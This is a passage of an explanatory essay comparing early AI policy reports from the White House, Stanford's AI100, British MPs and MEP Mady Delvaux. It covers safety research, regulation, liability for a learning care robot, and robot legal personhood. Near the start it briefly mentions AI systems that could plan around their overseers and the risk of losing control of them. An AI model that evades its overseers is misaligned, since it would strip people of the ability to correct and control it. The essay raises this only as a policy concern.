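Other present-day work would help less with more capable systems. Better test photographs for a photo-labelling program, for example, would do little to control a system that can plan around its overseers. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that machine-learning researchers often found it quicker to build something and see what happened than to work out the result beforehand. He thought this approach was useful for current systems but unacceptable for superintelligent ones, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. He wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where teams spend much of their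 time trying to break into their own systems.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, agreed with the subcommittee in its submission. It reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and saw losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. It therefore wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering, borrowing from other kinds of engineering. But it also warned that AI can act faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, and suggested that the government consider limiting AI's speed and scale in some settings.

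Cotton-Barratt accepted that safety research becomes easier as a technology gets closer, because researchers can then study real systems. He told the MPs that for most technologies it would have been too early to start. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme, and said that too few people were working on the problem. On his view, the subcommittee was right to connect present and future risks, but work on present risks would not be enough.

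### What later Stanford panels found

The One Hundred Year Study has since published two more reports. The second panel worried mainly about systems already in use. Its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, argued that AI had reached a turning point and that people now had to pay attention to its everyday uses and abuses, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*. Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021) adds that the panel wanted computer scientists to work with experts in law and the social sciences to limit the harm.

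The third report came out on 10 November 2026 and covers AI's entry into the mainstream (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, highlights the report's findings that AI "is not yet paying its way", that the public has had little say in AI's development, and that scaling (making models more capable by giving them more data and computing power) is reaching its limits.

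If scaling stops improving models, general AI could take longer to arrive. But developers can also improve models through better training methods. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure and manage them. The institute's summary of the third AI100 report covers subjects from battlefield targeting to synthetic media, and describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

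## Liability, regulation and oversight

All four groups wanted some outside oversight of AI makers, but they disagreed about whether governments needed new laws. The National Science and Technology Council wanted existing regulators to adapt their rules, one kind of product at a time, and Stanford's panel broadly agreed. The British MPs wanted an expert commission to advise the government first. Mady Delvaux wanted a European directive on robots, mainly so that people injured by a robot could get compensation.

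### Adapting the rules that exist

Felten's subcommittee thought a regulator should consider which risks AI adds to a product and which it reduces. If existing rules covered a risk, the regulator should check whether they were good enough before writing new ones. If new requirements would raise costs or delay useful products, it should look for a way to achieve the same safety with less cost or delay. People who answered the White House's request for comments generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise at that time.

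Drones were one of the subcommittee's two examples. In August 2016 a new Federal Aviation Administration rule allowed widespread non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. The drones had to fly in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator, and could not fly over people. The government planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe flying accumulated, an approach that does not require a regulator to define AI.

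Self-driving cars, the other example, are harder to evaluate because serious accidents are rare. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95 percent confident that its cars were no deadlier, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand test cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to drive that far, and a major software update might mean starting again. The subcommittee therefore wanted companies to share more safety data, since nobody consistently collected reports of minor crashes and near misses.

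The best argument for this approach is that the agencies already know the products and have legal powers over them. The car-safety regulator, for example, can recall a dangerous model. The agencies also needed people who understood AI, so the subcommittee recommended putting technical experts into senior regulatory discussions and exchanging staff with universities. The approach works less well for a product that falls under no single agency, such as a program that gives the same person medical, legal and financial advice. None of the subcommittee's 23 recommendations concerned who should pay when a system does harm.

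In AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)*, a chapter of the Stanford report, the panel agreed that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI had no clear definition and its risks differed too much from one field to another. But Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy (Annotated)* that AI would require "new or retooled laws".

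The panel's leading recommendation was technical expertise at every level of government. In AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)*, it warned that officials without it might block a promising system or approve a dangerous one on the manufacturer's word. The panel also saw a difficulty with regulating by field, because developers build software from general components, and the same component may end up in a game and in a medical device. Holding every component to medical standards seemed impractical, but so did allowing unregulated components in safety-critical products. The panel did not solve this problem, which is more important now that one language model can serve thousands of products.

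AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries as evidence against detailed rules. It describes how strict, detailed rules in Spain and France led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In Germany and the United States, broader goals, tough transparency requirements and real enforcement led companies to hire privacy specialists and take more responsibility themselves. Five countries are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their privacy rules. The finding also offers little support to companies that want light regulation, because the more successful countries enforced their rules.

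### A commission to advise first

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for AI. Its witnesses disagreed about how much to regulate. Innovate UK reported that researchers and companies wanted legal and ethical rules they could plan around. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory pointed out that people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated and investigators examine accidents thoroughly. The trade association techUK called governance frameworks "vital" but feared that too much regulation would stifle innovation and end Britain's lead.

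The MPs recommended a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. They wanted it to include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and members of the public, as well as engineers and people from industry. The commission would establish principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed "on limits to its progression". The MPs did not explain this phrase, which could refer to limits on particular uses of AI or on how capable AI systems should become. Limits on capability would go well beyond anything Felten's subcommittee proposed.

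Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation foundation Nesta, argued for such a body because it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". Several research institutes suggested Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment as a model. Her committee reported in 1984, and in 1990 Parliament created a licensing authority and banned research on human embryos more than 14 days old. An advisory body can therefore lead to a firm legal limit, but a government can also ignore its advisers, and the six years between Warnock's report and the law would be a long time in AI.

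On liability, the MPs mostly reported other people's views. The Law Society warned that judges can develop the law only after something has gone wrong, at considerable expense and stress to the people involved. In July 2016 the government had proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover drivers who had handed control to the car. The courts would then decide whether the manufacturer was responsible.

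### Delvaux's scheme

Delvaux started from a gap in the law. A court could order compensation if it could trace a robot's act to a person who should have foreseen and prevented it. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a victim could also claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but had to prove that a defect in the product had caused the damage. A robot that learns from its own experience might hurt somebody even if nobody had been careless and no defect could be found.

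She exaggerated the gap a little when she wrote that the directive could cover only manufacturing defects. The directive defined a defective product as one less safe than people are entitled to expect, which can include a badly designed one. Still, proving that a learning system is defective may be very difficult.

She proposed strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of fault. The 1985 directive already required no proof of fault, but victims had to prove a defect. Under her proposal, they would have to prove only that they had suffered damage and that the robot's behaviour had caused it.

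Delvaux then divided responsibility among the people involved. They would owe less the more autonomous the robot was, although anyone who had trained it for a long time would owe more. This could leave part of a loss uncompensated. For example, if a court attributed 30 percent of a €100,000 loss to the manufacturer's instructions, 20 percent to the owner's training and 50 percent to what the robot learned by itself, nobody would owe the remaining €50,000.

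Delvaux would have required producers to insure their robots against such losses, whereas car insurance covers mistakes by drivers. A compensation fund would pay when a robot had no insurance. Advanced robots would also go on a European register. Under one option, anyone could use a robot's registration number to look up the fund behind it and the limits on what that fund would pay.

A new European agency for robotics and AI would run the register, monitor the technology, recommend rules and report to the Parliament every year. Delvaux asked for "a proper budget" for the agency but declared that her proposal would have no financial implications. Her voluntary code would also ask engineers to protect people's safety, dignity and privacy and to disclose dangers promptly.

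She asked the Commission only to explore two other ideas. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a robot's fund might have limited liability for damage to property, but not for injuries. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", with a duty to make good any damage they caused.

### A care robot with no provable fault

Suppose a care robot learns over several months how an elderly woman likes to get out of bed. One morning it lifts her too soon and she breaks her hip. Investigators find no coding error, broken part or misuse, and nobody could have predicted what the robot had learned.

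Under the White House approach, the main response would come from a regulator, perhaps the Food and Drug Administration if the robot counted as a medical device. The regulator could investigate, restrict the robot and change its rules for machines that learn. These steps might protect other patients, but the woman would have to seek compensation under existing law.

American courts generally compensate only foreseeable injuries, so the AI100 panel thought a judge in such a case might find nobody liable and leave the loss with "the blameless victim", or might choose a human defendant more or less arbitrarily. The panel expected manufacturers' liability for their products to become more important, but did not propose a rule.

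In Britain she could sue for negligence or for a defective product. A negligence claim would probably fail because nobody had been careless. A product claim might succeed if the judge decided that people are entitled to expect a care robot not to break their bones, whatever it has learned. A ruling in her favour would help later victims, but she would have borne the risk and cost of the lawsuit. The MPs' commission could study the case and recommend a change in the law.

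Delvaux's rules would best serve a woman who broke her hip when a robot lifted her. Once she showed that she was injured and that the lift had caused it, the producer's insurer would pay, or the fund would if there were no insurer. The cost could be low. If 10,000 robots caused ten such injuries a year, at €50,000 each, insurers would need €50 per robot each year before expenses. However, if all producers paid the same premium, those with safer robots would gain nothing. Insurers would have to base premiums on each producer's record, which would be difficult for new robots because they have no record yet.

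A government could combine Delvaux's rules for compensating injured people with the White House's reliance on expert regulators to help prevent injuries. Neither approach requires robots to be legal persons.

### Should a robot be a legal person?

The law already treats companies as persons, so a company can own money, sign contracts and owe damages separately from its shareholders. If a robot had a similar status, people it harmed could claim from the robot's own fund without a dispute over whether the programmer, manufacturer or owner was responsible. The robot could also owe the €50,000 that nobody owed in the earlier example. The status might also help with machines that make contracts by themselves.

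In an October 2016 study commissioned by the European Parliament, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans warned against "a legal personality based on science fiction". She argued that a company can act as a legal person because human beings are behind it, whereas a robot would have to act for itself, without consciousness or a will of its own.

More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics made a similar case in an open letter to the European Commission in April 2018. They thought supporters of electronic personhood overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also rejected basing a robot's legal status on that of a human being, because this would give it human rights, or on that of a company or trust, because both need people to run them.

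The argument about human rights is weak, because companies have legal personality without most of those rights. Delvaux also had not proposed to treat robots as human, and she said in the European Parliament debate the day before the vote that there was no question of doing so.

The practical objections are stronger. A robot has only the money people give it, so making it liable creates no new source of compensation. If its fund holds €20,000 and it does €50,000 of damage, the victim loses €30,000 unless someone else is also liable. Damages can persuade a manufacturer to improve its next model, but they don't deter the robot. Compulsory insurance compensates the victim while keeping the manufacturer liable. Delvaux's own code for engineers placed responsibility on humans, not robots.

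### Did the governments lack a strategy?

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the White House report, the Commons report and Delvaux's draft. They found that all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic topics but lacked an overarching political vision and a long-term strategy. They wanted governments to lead in deciding what kind of society AI should help to create, with human dignity as its foundation, because they feared that companies would otherwise decide by default.

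The criticism fits the White House report well. The subcommittee wanted AI's benefits to be widely shared, but most of its recommendations were separate tasks for agencies, and it gave little idea of what should happen when innovation and fairness conflict. The research plan looked further ahead but covered only federally funded research. Cath and colleagues also complained that the subcommittee was fitting "new round pegs into old square holes" by relying on existing regulation. This complaint is less convincing for cars and drones, where the existing agencies had useful powers and experience. The British MPs wanted a commission to work out the principles, so they were asking for a strategy more than offering one.

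Delvaux came closer to offering a complete vision. She wanted a law covering developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, with updates if robots became more autonomous than expected, and she proposed an agency and a charter of values. Cath and colleagues acknowledged that her charter gave governments a role in long-term strategy. Her main weakness was the focus on robots. They also accepted that the three groups may not have meant to provide a complete vision, which would have been a lot to expect of a select committee or a rapporteur on civil law.

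### What became of the proposals

The British government replied to the MPs in January 2017 but did not set up the commission they had proposed. That November it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised on similar questions but never gained the independent legal status that ministers had planned. The AI Safety Institute followed in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests advanced models for serious dangers, which is a narrower and more technical job than the one the MPs proposed. The government set it up without the power to block a model's release.

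British law on self-driving cars went further. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This is close to what Delvaux wanted for robots, but it covers only self-driving cars.

Her own proposals became weaker before the Parliament voted on them. The Legal Affairs Committee's amended text, published by the European Parliament in January 2017, made these changes:

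| Subject | Delvaux's draft | The committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission chooses between strict liability and making the person best able to manage the risk liable |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | Other parties owe less | The trainer owes more, and for now a human must be responsible |
| Register | Advanced robots | Specific categories, where necessary |
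| Agency | The Commission should create one | The Commission should consider it |
| Electronic personhood | An option to explore, with "specific rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", with no mention of rights |

The committee also admitted that a new agency would cost money. It kept compulsory insurance and the compensation fund, although one passage limited insurance to categories of robot that needed it.

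The full European Parliament then adopted the resolution by a wide margin. Parliament's own summary gives the result as 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, while Parcel and Postal Technology International, a trade publication, reported 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

The Commission responded formally, according to Parltrack, but it never proposed the directive on robots. Instead, it reviewed the existing law on defective products. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, and the Parliament took the same position in an October 2020 resolution on AI liability.

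The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly aims to prevent harm. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on providers and users of high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Stanford panel had opposed regulating AI as a whole because risks vary by field, and the Act partly meets that objection by setting most duties according to use. Its rules for general-purpose models address the problem of components that end up in many different products. The Act's database of high-risk systems and the Commission's AI Office roughly correspond to the register and agency that Delvaux proposed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, many of which were due to apply from August 2026.

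In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The presumption would help the woman with the broken hip, but she would still lose if the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, whereas under Delvaux's proposals she would have been compensated even then.

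In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue someone who was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The American approach of adapting existing rules outlasted Obama's presidency. In 2020 Donald Trump's first administration told agencies to avoid regulation that needlessly held back AI. Joe Biden went further in October 2023, ordering developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Felten's subcommittee had relied on companies to volunteer information. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.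 Obama's officials had also wanted a consistent national framework for self-driving cars, but had left the states room to experiment.
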